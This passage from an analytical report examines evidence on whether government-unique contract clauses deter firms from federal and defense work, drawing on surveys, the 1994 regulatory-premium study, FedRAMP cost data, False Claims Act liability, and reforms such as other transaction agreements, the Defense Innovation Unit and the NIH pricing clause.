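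The cloud and Army figures are ceilings, and actual spending may be much lower. Even so, they make it hard to read the 2017 complaints as reasons these companies would stay out of the defense market. Predictions from the interviews about which firms would leave that market would have been badly wrong for the three best-known ones.

The same history can also support the reformers' case. Microsoft's $1.7 billion came from outside the FAR, so the company may have sold more because it could avoid the terms it disliked. These companies are also very large and can spread the cost of a compliance department over billions of dollars in sales. Their success is weak evidence about whether a firm of Larkfield's size could do the same.

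Some companies have refused defense work. RAND cites a 2011 book by Jacques Gansler, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, which says Hewlett Packard, 3M and Corning declined to join important defense research projects. Gansler blamed complex government rules, including specialized cost accounting and the need to make subcontractors follow terms unique to the Pentagon. This is much better evidence for the deterrence argument than a survey percentage because it identifies the companies, what they turned down and roughly which rules were responsible. However, these were research projects, where the accounting rules are far heavier than in an ordinary purchase of commercial software.

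The people answering these surveys also have an interest in the result, since a company loses nothing by calling compliance a burden and may get lighter rules. According to Seeds (2025), in *NDIA Legislative Update*, NDIA's policy staff engage policymakers directly and coordinate congressional testimony and comments on regulations, though NDIA says it is not a lobbying firm. One of the staff's goals for that year's defense legislation was to "reduce barriers to entry".

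Moshe Schwartz, an NDIA fellow, cited the 2026 survey when he told the House Small Business Committee that there were too many acquisition rules (*Statement of Moshe Schwartz*, 2026). He pointed to a question about what companies found most difficult about government processes: 56 percent named the burden of the acquisition process and paperwork, and 33 percent named regulation. He asked for streamlining but said he did not want to remove most regulation. Using the survey to argue for streamlining doesn't make its answers false, and companies sometimes have a reason to hold back criticism. RAND promised its interviewees anonymity because they might fear that criticizing the Pentagon would cost them contracts.

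Surveys about a single named requirement would be more useful for judging a proposed safety condition. Most of those available concern the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which requires defense contractors to show that they protect sensitive government information. In Washington Technology's *GovCon market grew in 2025, but challenges are mounting* (2026), 59 percent of surveyed contractors expected the requirement to apply to them. In another contractor survey, reported by MeriTalk, 53 percent said their cybersecurity budget was about right and 68 percent expected it to rise. The accompanying report concluded that contractors struggled less with investment than with changing requirements and with producing evidence that customers and regulators would trust.

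This complaint is more specific than any in the general surveys, and it suggests a remedy, which is to keep the requirement stable and say clearly what counts as proof. But both surveys covered existing contractors, so they missed any firms that the requirement had already driven out.

### Companies that never bid

Defenders of the deterrence argument can fairly object to much of this evidence, because the firms that clauses deter most never bid and are the hardest to find. A survey that leaves them out will understate how much clauses matter.

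The problem is serious in RAND's sample. All 16 firms already had defense contracts, worth between about $2,500 and $488,000, and 15 had also lost bids. With its sponsor's agreement, RAND left out companies that had not registered as vendors. It acknowledged that some of them might be very innovative and lack the interest, willingness or capacity to meet contracting requirements.

Schwartz cited a GAO finding that the number of small businesses receiving defense contracts fell by 43 percent between fiscal 2011 and 2020, while the Pentagon's spending with small businesses rose by about 15 percent. He told the committee that many companies had chosen not to work with the department, but the same figures would result if officials had bundled their purchases into fewer, larger contracts. To explain the decline, Schwartz quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was complaining mainly about unsteady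 demand when he called the department "a bad customer" that keeps changing its mind about what it wants.

Companies that stay out of the federal market might not blame contract clauses if asked. A company that has never read a federal solicitation knows the clauses only by reputation, and it may not know whom to call. RAND describes a 2004 Commerce Department assessment, commissioned by the Air Force, that included companies outside the defense market. Those companies said the biggest impediment to entering it was a lack of information about opportunities and contract procedures. They also found procurement so complex that it discouraged them from trying, and the assessment reported that complexity had forced some existing suppliers out. Surveys of current contractors therefore probably understate deterrence overall, but the deterrence they miss may have as much to do with lack of information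 and general complexity as with particular clauses.

A better survey would draw from a list unrelated to procurement, such as a commercial directory of software firms, so that it includes companies that have never bid. The researcher would offer half of the firms a hypothetical federal order with the clause in question and the other half the same order without it, then ask each whether it would submit a quote. The difference between the two groups would estimate how many firms the clause deters, separately from their other complaints. The survey would still measure only what companies say they would do.

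## What clauses cost, and when a cost becomes a refusal

Companies say government-unique terms are expensive, but nobody has a good recent figure for what a seller of commercial products spends on them. The most quoted estimate is that Pentagon rules add about 18 percent to the cost of what the department buys. It comes from ten contractor sites in 1994, and the rules that contribute most to it would not apply to Larkfield, the invented software firm. It also measures the combined cost of the rules, while a firm deciding whether to accept a new clause cares about how much that clause would add to its costs.

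### The 18 percent premium

The consulting firm Coopers & Lybrand and its partner TASC did the study between March and October 1994 at the request of William Perry, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, and published it that year as *The Department of Defense (DoD) Regulatory Cost Premium*. Drezner, Raman and colleagues later reviewed its methods for RAND in *Measuring the Statutory and Regulatory Constraints on DoD Acquisition* (2006).

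The ten sites had $7.2 billion in military sales between them, and the consultants interviewed about 1,000 employees there. They asked the manager of each department how its costs would change if the best commercial practices replaced all Pentagon regulation and oversight. They then added up the answers and calculated:

premium = compliance costs ÷ value-added costs

Value-added costs are a contractor's total costs minus what it pays for materials and subcontracts. The premium averaged 18 percent across the ten sites, with each site weighted equally. At sites that did only defense work, it was 22 percent.

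The 18 percent figure is easy to misread because it applies only to the contractor's own costs, not to what it pays suppliers. Suppose a contractor has costs of $100 million and pays $60 million of that to suppliers. Eighteen percent of the remaining $40 million is $7.2 million, or about 7 percent of the total. The premium would be 18 percent of the total only if the suppliers had the same burden. Many suppliers have some burden, because contractors flow clauses down to them, but the study did not show that it was equally heavy. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1996) nevertheless describes the result as an 18 percent increase in the price the Pentagon pays.

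RAND pointed out that these numbers, often called "actual data", are estimates by contractors' own staff. Other studies of the same period put the premium anywhere from 5 to 200 percent, mostly on thinner evidence. GAO's *Cost of Products Sold to DOD* (1994) came very close, with officials at 12 companies estimating that federal rules and specifications added 19 percent on average. This is only weak confirmation, because both studies asked companies how much the government's rules cost them.

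The consultants traced about half of the premium to ten requirements. The three largest were a military quality standard (1.7 percentage points), certified cost or pricing data (1.3) and a system for controlling costs and schedules (0.9). Larkfield's fixed-price sale of commercial software would normally involve none of these three. The Pentagon stopped applying the quality standard to new systems in 1995, Congress exempted commercial products from certified cost data in 1996, and the control system applied to contracts that reimbursed the supplier's costs. The 18 percent is therefore an estimate of what the rules cost defense contractors in 1994 and a poor guide to the cost of the Part 12 clauses.

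### How much of the premium went away

The 24 most expensive requirements accounted for 13.4 points of the 18 percent premium attributed to the rules. A Pentagon working group reviewed those requirements and concluded that removing them could save the department less than half of those 13.4 points.

Ten contractors then joined a Pentagon project to find the savings in practice. By the end of 1995 they had identified about $119 million in savings, roughly 1 percent of a value-added base of $9.6 billion. The Pentagon told GAO that the work was still in progress and that drawing conclusions from it was "pure speculation". GAO replied that four of the ten contractors were not actively looking for further ideas that would raise the total substantially. Five participants' own estimates for the ten most expensive requirements ranged from 1.2 to 6.1 percent, compared with 8.5 percent in the original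 study.

GAO's explanation was that the consultants had counted the requirements' costs and ignored their benefits. Some requirements made good business sense, it said, and contractors would have imposed similar ones on themselves. The consultants had tried to allow for this by asking managers about a switch to commercial practice rather than the removal of all controls. If GAO was right, the managers still overestimated how much of their work they would have dropped.

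Wider reviews of the 1990s reforms found modest savings. Three that RAND collected put the figure at around 4 percent. A fourth, covering 33 weapons programs, projected a 2 percent rise in costs because increases elsewhere and new spending would outweigh the savings. Some pilot programs did much better, with estimated savings of 15 to 35 percent in research and development. The best-documented of these bought fairly simple weapons in large numbers and drew heavily on commercial products, so their savings may not carry over to complex systems, though they are more encouraging for commercial buying.

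Contractors and military offices put the reforms into practice unevenly, and nobody could observe what the same programs would have cost under the old rules, so the missing savings don't prove that the burden was imaginary. But they are a good reason to distrust estimates based on asking people how much time rules take up. RAND's next study, *Measuring the Statutory and Regulatory Constraints on Department of Defense Acquisition*, had staff in the government's own weapons offices log their hours, and reported that, contrary to widespread belief, they did not spend excessive time on compliance. The study did not measure hours at companies.

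### What federal cloud security approval costs

A more useful example for a software firm is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs. Agencies are supposed to use only cloud services that have passed FedRAMP's security review. The requirement acts like a government-unique clause because a private hospital may want good security but will not ask for FedRAMP approval.

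For *Cloud Security* (2024), GAO questioned 13 cloud providers about services authorized between 2020 and 2022. Eight gave cost estimates, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and totaled $12.4 million, or about $1.6 million per provider. The estimates vary partly because providers counted different costs. One provider reported $367,000 but counted only its outside assessor, while a small business reported $3 million and included its staff, contractors, assessor and changes to its infrastructure. Four of the eight left out labor and contractor support, so the lower figures are probably too low.

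The cost weighs much more heavily on small sellers. If Larkfield had one federal contract worth $100,000 a year, even the lowest estimate would use up three years of revenue from it. A provider with $100 million in annual federal sales could pay the highest estimate with less than 4 percent of one year's sales. An older study for the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, found the same pattern in the cost of regulation, paperwork and tax compliance generally. That cost was about $5,000 per employee a year in firms with fewer than 500 employees and about $3,400 in larger ones.

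Some of the cost also fell on the providers' other business. Eight told GAO that meeting the requirements was costly and slow, several because they had to re-engineer services built for commercial customers. Four said they had to duplicate functions such as vulnerability management in separate commercial and federal environments. These providers stayed in the market, but FedRAMP (2025) admitted that its rules had in effect forced companies to build versions for agencies that were "less effective, lower quality, and more expensive" than the commercial ones. Nearly every service FedRAMP authorized in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was a government-focused version.

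In late 2024, a new provider could also expect the whole process to take two to three years after it found an agency willing to sponsor it. Four providers told GAO that finding a sponsor was difficult. Some agencies wanted a service but did not want to pay for the review. The agencies in GAO's sample estimated that reviews had cost them between $12,000 and $706,000 per service.

The program has changed a great deal since then:

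- **Review time.** According to GSA (2025), authorizations fell from over a year on average to about five weeks. The clock starts when a provider submits its documents, so this leaves out the time it spends preparing them.
- **Volume.** FedRAMP authorized 144 services in fiscal 2025, compared with just over 350 in its first 13 years. Nearly 90 services were already waiting when the year began, so the jump does not show that new firms had decided to enter.
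- **Sponsorship.** A new route called 20x requires no agency sponsor and relies heavily on automated checks, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FedRAMP Proposes Updates to Authorization Process* explains. It opened widely in the summer of 2026, and FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) gives June 11, 2027 as the last day for new applications under the old route.
- **Continuing duties.** Approval still brings yearly costs. The 2026 rules require quarterly reports and notices of significant changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

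The reforms have probably reduced costs as well as delays, but no official figures show by how much. In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed that providers and assessors report what each assessment cost. It dropped the plan a month later, after companies objected that the prices were private business information. Some commenters also warned that firms might falsify the numbers, according to FedRAMP's *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026). The next estimate will therefore rely on what companies choose to publish.

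### When a broken promise becomes a false claim

A compliance budget leaves out the firm's liability if it gets something wrong. A supplier that breaks an ordinary contract usually owes the customer the loss it caused. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly submits a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of about $14,000 to $29,000 per claim at 2025 rates. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so the government need not prove that the supplier meant to cheat.

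A certification is often what connects the two. Suppose Larkfield has accepted the clause requiring it to keep records of everyone who works on its code, and certifies on each monthly invoice that it is doing so. It stops keeping the records to save $15,000 a year, and goes on certifying. After three years it has sent 36 false invoices. If a court values the government's loss at the $45,000 Larkfield saved, the bill looks like this:

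| | Breach of contract | False Claims Act |
|---|---|---|
| Government's loss | $45,000 | $45,000 × 3 = $135,000 |
| Penalties | None | 36 × $14,000 = $504,000 |
| **Total** | **$45,000** | **$639,000** |

The total could be much higher if the court decided that the software was worthless to the government without the records, because the court would then triple the full $300,000 price.

In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a claim for payment can be fraudulent even without an explicit certification, if it makes specific statements about what the supplier provided but hides a violation that makes those statements misleading. The violation must also be material to the government's decision to pay, which is a demanding test. If an agency knows about a violation and keeps paying, the case against the supplier becomes much weaker. An honest mistake or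 an ordinary breach does not meet the standard.

Lawyers treat this exposure as a separate cost because it doesn't rise and fall with the cost of compliance. A clause with a clear test may be expensive to meet but safe to certify, while a vague clause may require almost no work but expose the firm to liability because it can't be sure its certification is true. The act also lets private individuals, including the firm's own employees, sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Defending such a suit is expensive even for a firm that wins. A private customer with the same clause would have none of these remedies.

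### The participation condition

These costs can go into one test of whether a firm should sell to the government. It sells if:

P + V > C + L + S

- P is the yearly profit on federal sales, before the costs on the right-hand side.
- V is strategic value, such as experience or a reputation that helps the firm win other customers.
- C is the fixed cost of compliance, which is roughly the same however much the firm sells.
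- L is expected liability, or the chance of a claim multiplied by what it would cost.
- S is spillover cost, which the clauses impose on the firm's non-government business.

A firm's surplus from federal work is the amount by which its gains from that work exceed the burdens. A new clause deters the firm only if the burden it adds is larger than that surplus.

The test should include only costs that the firm could avoid by not selling to the government. A provider that spent $1 million on FedRAMP approval last year cannot recover the money by leaving, so it should ignore that cost and count only the expense of keeping the approval. A newcomer has to count the full amount. The same requirement can therefore keep new firms out without driving existing suppliers away.

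Suppose Larkfield has expanded its federal business and now earns $400,000 a year from it before compliance costs of $350,000. For simplicity, assume the business has no strategic value, expected liability or spillover cost, so Larkfield's surplus is $50,000. A new clause that costs $20,000 a year would cut the surplus to $30,000, and Larkfield would still be better off staying. A clause that costs $60,000 a year would leave it losing $10,000 a year, so it would do better to quit.

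Castermere, a much larger hypothetical software company, nets $130 million a year from federal sales after all its current costs and has $20 billion in commercial revenue. A clause that cost it $5 million would not change its decision to sell to the government. But suppose an agency proposes a clause that would require changes to the product Castermere sells to everyone, at a cost of 1 percent of its commercial revenue. That would be $200 million, which is more than Castermere nets from its federal sales in a year.

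| Firm | Surplus before | Added burden | Surplus after | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | Stays |
| Larkfield | $50,000 | $60,000 | −$10,000 | Leaves |
| Castermere | $130 million | $5 million | $125 million | Stays |
| Castermere | $130 million | $200 million | −$70 million | Refuses, renegotiates or builds a separate version |

Castermere has more choices than Larkfield. If it could build and run a separate government version for $40 million a year, it would still net $90 million, and its commercial customers would notice no change. It might also persuade the agency to limit the clause to the copies the government uses. Refusing makes sense only if neither option works.

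The arithmetic assumes fixed prices. If Larkfield could raise its federal prices enough to bring in another $15,000 a year, it would accept the $60,000 clause. It could probably raise them that much if its rivals had to meet the same clause at similar cost, so the simple test overstates how often a clause drives firms away.

### Why one more clause can be harmless or decisive

Whether a supplier accepts a new clause depends on how the clause's cost compares with the supplier's remaining surplus. In the two cases, Larkfield's total burden is $350,000 both when it accepts one clause and when it refuses another. An estimate of the total burden, such as 18 percent, gives neither the new clause's cost nor the remaining surplus. The argument's third premise is therefore unjustified, because what is true of the accumulated clauses may not be true of one more.

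The order of the clauses also matters. If agencies imposed three $20,000 clauses on Larkfield one after another, it would accept the first two and leave over the third. This is how the Section 809 Panel's "collective" effect could work, and it makes blame hard to assign. Larkfield's chief executive might truthfully blame the third clause, but dropping either of the others would also have kept the company in.

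Some clauses add much more burden than others, so dividing the total by the number of clauses doesn't show how much each one adds. The first clause that requires audited records may force a firm to buy a system and hire someone to run it, while a second clause that uses the same records may cost almost nothing. A clause that requires little work can also create a large liability. If a clause cost Larkfield $5,000 to follow and carried a one-in-ten chance each year of a $639,000 judgment, its added burden would be $68,900, enough to push the firm out.

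To predict how many suppliers a new clause would deter, an agency would need to know how many have a surplus smaller than the burden the clause adds. None of the compliance-cost studies measured this.

A larger firm can bear larger fixed costs, but its size doesn't protect it from spillover, which grows with its commercial business. Castermere can absorb a fixed cost more than 2,000 times the largest Larkfield could bear, but it should refuse a clause that costs it more than 0.65 percent of its commercial revenue. A smaller company that made nearly all its money from the government could accept the same clause without much trouble, because it would have little commercial business to damage.

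## What firms did when clauses were removed

Four US reforms help test whether removing government-unique clauses brings in new firms. New firms arrived after some of these reforms, but the best-known ones also gave firms money, faster decisions and officials who would talk to them. Only one reform removed a single clause and little else, and the number of comparable agreements rose by about a quarter afterward.

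| Reform | What happened to the clauses | What else changed | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other transaction agreements | Most standard clauses no longer applied | Negotiated terms, often faster awards, much more money | None |
| Defense Innovation Unit | The same, for prototypes | Outreach, prototype funding, a catalogue for military buyers | Similar defense contractors |
| Air Force open topics | No change | Firms chose what to propose | Applicants that narrowly lost |
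| National Institutes of Health pricing clause | One clause went | A growing budget, a new type of agreement | None |

### Other transaction agreements

The Defense Department's yearly obligations under other transaction agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024, GAO reported in 2025. Nearly all the growth had happened by fiscal 2021, when the total included $3.4 billion for a COVID-19 vaccine. It is hard to tell from these totals which firms entered the defense market. The Pentagon used the same type of agreement for its 2025 deals with frontier AI developers.

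From fiscal 2021 through 2024, about 94 percent of the money, or $59 billion, went to agreements in which officials recorded "a significant extent" of nontraditional participation. A high figure is almost inevitable, because such participation is one of the legal conditions that allow the department to use a prototype agreement.

The 94 percent figure also counts the full value of each agreement. Suppose an established arms manufacturer wins a $50 million prototype agreement and pays Larkfield, the invented software firm, $1 million for its scheduling engine. If the official in charge decides the engine is a key technology, all $50 million counts toward the 94 percent. GAO found that the department does not know how much of the $59 billion reached nontraditional contractors, or whether they were main contractors or subcontractors.

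The largest recipients were mostly not newcomers:

| Recipient, fiscal 2021–2024 | Obligations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Four consortium managers | $24.5 billion | 39% |
| Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon | $8.2 billion | 13% |
| Microsoft and AstraZeneca (both nontraditional) | $3.2 billion | 5% |
| All other vendors | $27.0 billion | 43% |

A consortium manager runs a group of companies and passes most of the money to the members that do the work. In four consortia that GAO examined, 80 to 85 percent of members were nontraditional, and they led about 50 to 60 percent of projects. This is better evidence that the agreements reach nontraditional firms, although it counts projects rather than dollars, and these firms are not necessarily new to government contracting.

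The government's contract database is supposed to show which consortium members did the work, but 395 of the 2,431 consortium records GAO checked listed the consortium's manager instead. For some agreements, the database copies the original award's details into every later project, so officials cannot enter the right company. Congress told the department to set up a process by December 2025 for tracking awards to nontraditional contractors.

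The pattern was similar earlier, in fiscal 2016 through 2018. GAO found that a nontraditional company or nonprofit research institution participated significantly in 88 percent of awards and later funding actions, while 71 percent of the money went to three consortium managers and two traditional contractors. One of the two contractors, Lockheed Martin, already did defense work under the standard clauses. It received a $17.5 million agreement for drone sensors because it had to collaborate with four companies that already had such agreements.

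A contracting official at the Space Development Agency, which buys military satellites, told GAO that the agreements had attracted and kept nontraditional companies that would not otherwise have worked with the agency. This is direct testimony that government-unique clauses deter suppliers, though it comes from a buyer and not from the companies.

Ten of the 18 weapons programs in GAO's case studies had moved or planned to move from these agreements to standard contracts, which brought the clauses back. Officials reported only minor difficulties. If the clauses were a powerful deterrent, some suppliers should have left. In two Army programs, nontraditional suppliers struggled with the cost-accounting requirements. The main contractor in one program bought the supplier, and the main contractor in the other helped its suppliers comply, which added two to three months. Officials in two other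 programs said that their suppliers' willingness to accept standard terms would influence which kind of contract they used next. Many of the suppliers were subcontractors, so they worked for a large company rather than directly for the government.

Hart's *Keeping Score on Procurement Reform* (2026) found that nontraditional contractors received about 25 percent of defense spending throughout fiscal 2012 to 2025. Their share might have grown if the agreements had drawn in a great many firms. The share spent on commercial technology stayed between 16 and 20 percent, apart from a jump during the pandemic. Hart works for Palantir, which wants the Pentagon to buy more commercial products and has sued over the issue.

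These shares would change slowly even if a reform succeeded. Hart estimates that only about a fifth of each year's money is available for new purchases, and other transaction agreements account for roughly 4 percent of the total. The flat trend is therefore evidence that the defense market was not transformed, but many small firms could have entered without changing the trend.

### The Defense Innovation Unit

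The Pentagon founded the Defense Innovation Unit in 2015 to bring commercial technology into the military. The unit publishes a description of a military problem, invites short proposals and pays selected firms to build prototypes under other transaction agreements. It made 450 prototype awards to 389 vendors between June 2016 and September 2023, according to its *FY 2023 Annual Report*. It classified 87 percent of recipients as nontraditional and 38 percent as first-time defense vendors.

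The 38 percent figure is more useful, since a first-time vendor really is new to the department. But the unit gave no comparable figure for ordinary defense contracts, and some of these firms might have started selling to the department without the unit.

Later figures raise doubts about the count. The unit's director, Beck (2025), reported 531 awards to 411 vendors and a first-time share of 32 percent in congressional testimony, *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*. The earlier 38 percent of 389 vendors is about 148 firms, but 32 percent of 411 is about 132, and a running total of first-time vendors can't fall. The percentages may instead refer to awards, in which case both come to about 170 and hardly any of the 81 awards made in fiscal 2024 would have gone to first-time vendors. Elsewhere in the testimony, Beck put the share of first-time vendors at "over one-third".

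When a prototype succeeds, the unit lists it in a catalogue from which military offices can buy. *Defence innovation and procurement reform* (Kapstein, Ospital and Wolff, 2026) matched 115 listed firms with 456 unlisted defense contractors in similar industries, places and product lines. It then measured how each group's chance of winning defense contracts changed when the listed firms entered the catalogue.

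Listing raised a firm's chance of winning at least one defense contract in a given year by 11.7 percentage points. With controls for firm age, revenue, number of employees and patents, the estimate was 10.9 points. Both figures are averages over the year of listing and the year after. For the year after listing alone, the estimate was 7.8 points, too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

A firm gets into the catalogue only by building something that works for a military customer, so it would probably have better prospects than an unlisted firm even without the listing. The unit has funded prototypes for only about 6 percent of the proposals it received. To account for this, Kapstein and colleagues also compared listed firms with firms that entered the catalogue later. The estimate rose to 16.1 points, though it rested on only 53 listed firms. The unit's choice of promising firms therefore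 doesn't seem to explain the whole effect.

The study does not measure the effect of removing clauses. Its outcome excludes the prototype agreements and counts contracts in the government's ordinary procurement data, most of which presumably contained the usual clauses. The listed firms signed these contracts anyway. Kapstein and colleagues attribute the effect they found to lower transaction costs and better information about what firms sell and what the military wants. Having fewer clauses at the prototype stage may have contributed to the lower transaction costs, but the researchers did not measure that contribution separately.

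According to Kapstein and colleagues' summary of GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), officials involved in the unit's successful projects credited other factors, including frequent contact between firms and military users, staff who understood both defense and commercial technology, and broadly worded problem statements. The unit also helps companies meet the government requirements that remain in force. Beck described trial programs that give firms part-time access to security officers and to experts on getting software approved for military networks. For a small firm, part-time access to a security officer may help almost as much as removing the requirement.

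### Open topics at the Air Force

An Air Force reform had large effects even though the contract clauses stayed the same. In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) studied the Air Force's part of the Small Business Innovation Research program, which pays small firms for early research and development. In a conventional competition, the Air Force specifies the technology it wants, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it also began running open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

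In both types of competition, three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available budget determined the cutoff for winning. Firms just above and just below the cutoff should be similar except that one group won, so later differences between them are good evidence of the award's effect. The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program.

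Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of later getting a defense contract outside the program by 11.4 percentage points, compared with an average chance of about 17 percent across the sample. Winning a conventional award had no positive effect, although it was worth about $150,000 and an open award about $50,000. The estimates are imprecise, and Howell and colleagues advise caution about the exact size of the effect.

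Applicants to open competitions were on average younger and smaller than applicants to conventional ones, and more of them came from centers of venture capital such as the San Francisco Bay Area. But the success of the open competitions did not depend only on attracting new kinds of applicant. Among 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one, winning an open award raised the chance of a later defense contract by about 15 percentage points.

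The reform therefore helped firms enter the defense market simply by letting them choose what to offer. Its effect was about as large as the one Kapstein and colleagues found for the Defense Innovation Unit, whose prototype stage did avoid most clauses. The two estimates cover different firms and different steps, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of the clauses. But they do show that an 11-point gain does not prove that clauses had been the obstacle.

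The Air Force study included only firms that had applied, so all of them were at least willing to consider federal terms. It cannot show how many other firms the clauses kept away, or whether more would have applied if the Air Force had also removed clauses.

### Money, speed and outreach

Both studies cite Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons and military software, as a success story. The company won its first government contract in an open Air Force competition in 2019. The Defense Innovation Unit listed its first Anduril product in 2021, and by 2025 the company's annual sales to the Defense Department had reached $300 million, according to Kapstein and colleagues. Each reform plausibly helped, but Anduril also had venture capital, and nobody can say how much of its growth depended on the absence of the clauses.

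Of the 114 listed firms in the main estimate by Kapstein and colleagues, 49 had also received Defense Department awards for small-business research. The researchers removed those firms and still found an effect of 13.3 points, which helps to separate the unit's effect from that of the research awards. They could not isolate the effect of lighter contract terms in the same way, because every firm in the catalogue had received those terms together with prototype money and official attention.

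The participation condition shows why a package is hard to interpret. Suppose federal work would lose Larkfield $30,000 a year, so it stays out. An agency then drops the record-keeping clause, which saves Larkfield $15,000, and offers a paid trial that adds $40,000 to its yearly profit:

| What the agency does | Larkfield's yearly surplus | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$30,000 | Stays out |
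| Drops the clause only | −$15,000 | Stays out |
| Offers the paid trial only | $10,000 | Enters |
| Does both | $25,000 | Enters |

Someone who saw only the first and last rows might credit the missing clause, although the money alone would have been enough. With a smaller trial worth $20,000, Larkfield would enter only if the agency both offered the money and dropped the clause. Dropping the clause would then be necessary but not sufficient, and the observer would still see the same outcomes in those two rows.

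Speed also makes it hard to isolate the effect of removing clauses. Army officials told GAO that internal reviews of other transaction agreements were at least two months shorter than those for standard contracts. Some of that time saving comes from skipping standard procedures rather than from leaving out clauses, and an agency could shorten its reviews without changing the contract. According to the Defense Department's guide, these agreements are also not always faster, because the two sides may have to negotiate every term.

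None of the three defense reforms removed a clause while keeping the money, the speed and the outreach the same.

### The National Institutes of Health pricing clause

The closest case comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) signs cooperative research and development agreements, under which government scientists work with a company that may receive a license to the resulting inventions. In 1989, NIH's parent agency adopted a clause calling for "a reasonable relationship" between a licensed product's price, the public investment in it and the public's health needs. A company seeking an exclusive license might have to provide evidence that its price met this standard.

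Companies and some officials thought the clause deterred partners. NIH had a panel of consultants review it, along with the scope of the agreements and companies' access to them (NIH 1994). BioWorld reported that the panel unanimously recommended dropping it as a standard term. NIH did so in April 1995, when its director, Harold Varmus, said the clause had "driven industry away from potentially beneficial scientific collaborations".

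NIH signed an average of 32 agreements a year between 1990 and 1995, then 87 in 1996 and 153 in 1997, after the clause was removed. This increase appears to prove him right. Conservatives for Property Rights, an advocacy group, cited it in 2021 to warn against policies similar to the removed clause.

Love (2021), in *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH*, showed that most of the jump came from a change in what NIH counted. In 1996 it began to issue a second type of agreement, for sharing research materials. Of the 153 agreements in 1997, 121 were of this new type and 32 were standard ones, exactly the average from when the clause was in force. Love wrote for Knowledge Ecology International, an advocacy group on the other side of the dispute, but his yearly figures come from NIH's own statistics and allow a like-for-like comparison:

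| | 1991–1995 | 1996–2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agreements | 160 | 624 | +290% |
| Standard agreements | 160 | 201 | +26% |
| Standard agreements per $1 billion of NIH budget | 3.2 | 2.8 | −13% |

The clause disappeared partway through fiscal 1995, but this hardly matters, because the total for 1990 through 1994 is also 160.

Love argues that materials agreements were essentially a new label for simpler transfer agreements that NIH already used. If so, they should not count as new collaborations. But he did not show how many transfer agreements there were before and after 1996, so some of the 423 materials agreements signed by 2000 may have been new collaborations. Including them all certainly overstates the effect of dropping the clause, though leaving them all out could understate it.

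The years before the clause give the deterrence argument some support. The number of standard agreements grew from 1 in 1985 to 42 in 1989, then fell to 32 in 1990 and stopped growing. But new programs usually grow fast at first, and growth did not resume after the clause was removed. The yearly number ranged from 32 to 48 from 1996 through 2005, then dropped to 22 in 2006, lower than in any year with the clause.

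This case isolates the effect of a clause better than the other three, because NIH removed one term on a known date and the standard agreement existed before and after. It still lacks a comparison group, such as another agency that signed similar agreements and never used the clause. An index of biotechnology share prices also almost tripled between the end of 1995 and the end of 1999, which would have given companies more money for research whatever the contract terms.

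Standard agreements rose from 32 to about 40 a year. If dropping the clause caused the whole increase, the clause had been deterring about one agreement in five. But if agreements would otherwise have grown in line with NIH's budget, there would have been about 46 a year even with the clause, and its removal explains none of the increase. The case is therefore consistent with the clause having deterred anywhere from none to about a fifth of standard agreements, a much smaller effect than the fourfold increase in the combined figures would imply.

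That range is a rough estimate, and the true effect could lie outside it. Something else may have held down the number of agreements after 1995 and hidden a larger effect. Counting agreements also gives a minor laboratory study the same weight as work on a major drug, even though companies with the most valuable products had the most to fear from a pricing clause.

Companies signed 192 agreements between 1990 and 1995, almost all of them while the clause was a standard term. Yet the clause should have deterred many firms, because it threatened the price a company could charge all its customers, a potentially very large spillover cost.

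## What firms did when clauses were added or insisted on

When an agency adds a clause to existing contracts, each firm has to sign, bargain or lose the work, and outsiders can sometimes count how many firms did each. In the cases below, most suppliers signed. Two large companies, Oracle and Pfizer, avoided terms that would have affected their commercial business, and both kept selling to the federal government.

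### Changes sent to every contract holder

GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, one of the government-wide contracts that Larkfield's contracting officer checked first, is a large set of standing contracts from which any agency can order. GSA changes the terms by sending every holder the same modification. A holder that doesn't accept it can lose its listing in the online catalogues where agencies shop.

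In October 2019, GSA merged 24 contract schedules into one, and in February 2020 it began asking existing holders to accept the updated terms. About 85 percent had done so before the July 31 deadline, according to FedScoop's *Most contractors have accepted GSA's Mass Mod* (2020). The change was mostly administrative, so the other 15 percent were probably slow rather than opposed. This is a useful baseline for more contested clauses, since many firms may be slow to sign even when they have little to object to.

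The ban on certain Chinese telecoms equipment required much more of firms. From August 2020, agencies could not contract with a company that used the equipment, even if only in work unrelated to the government. A firm with banned cameras in its warehouse had to replace them or give up federal sales. GSA later reported that it had modified all of its schedule contracts to include the clause. This doesn't show that every contract holder accepted it, because a holder that refused and lost its contract would have dropped out of the count.

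In 2021, GSA added a clause requiring contractors to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19 and to follow mask and distancing rules. GSA warned that contract holders who did not accept it could receive no new orders after November 14 and might disappear from its websites. GSA reported that the clause was added to more than 30,000 contracts through modifications that both sides had to agree to. According to the consultancy Federal Schedules, some holders did not accept, and GSA removed them from its catalogues. GSA's figure counts only acceptances, so it can't be used to calculate an acceptance rate.

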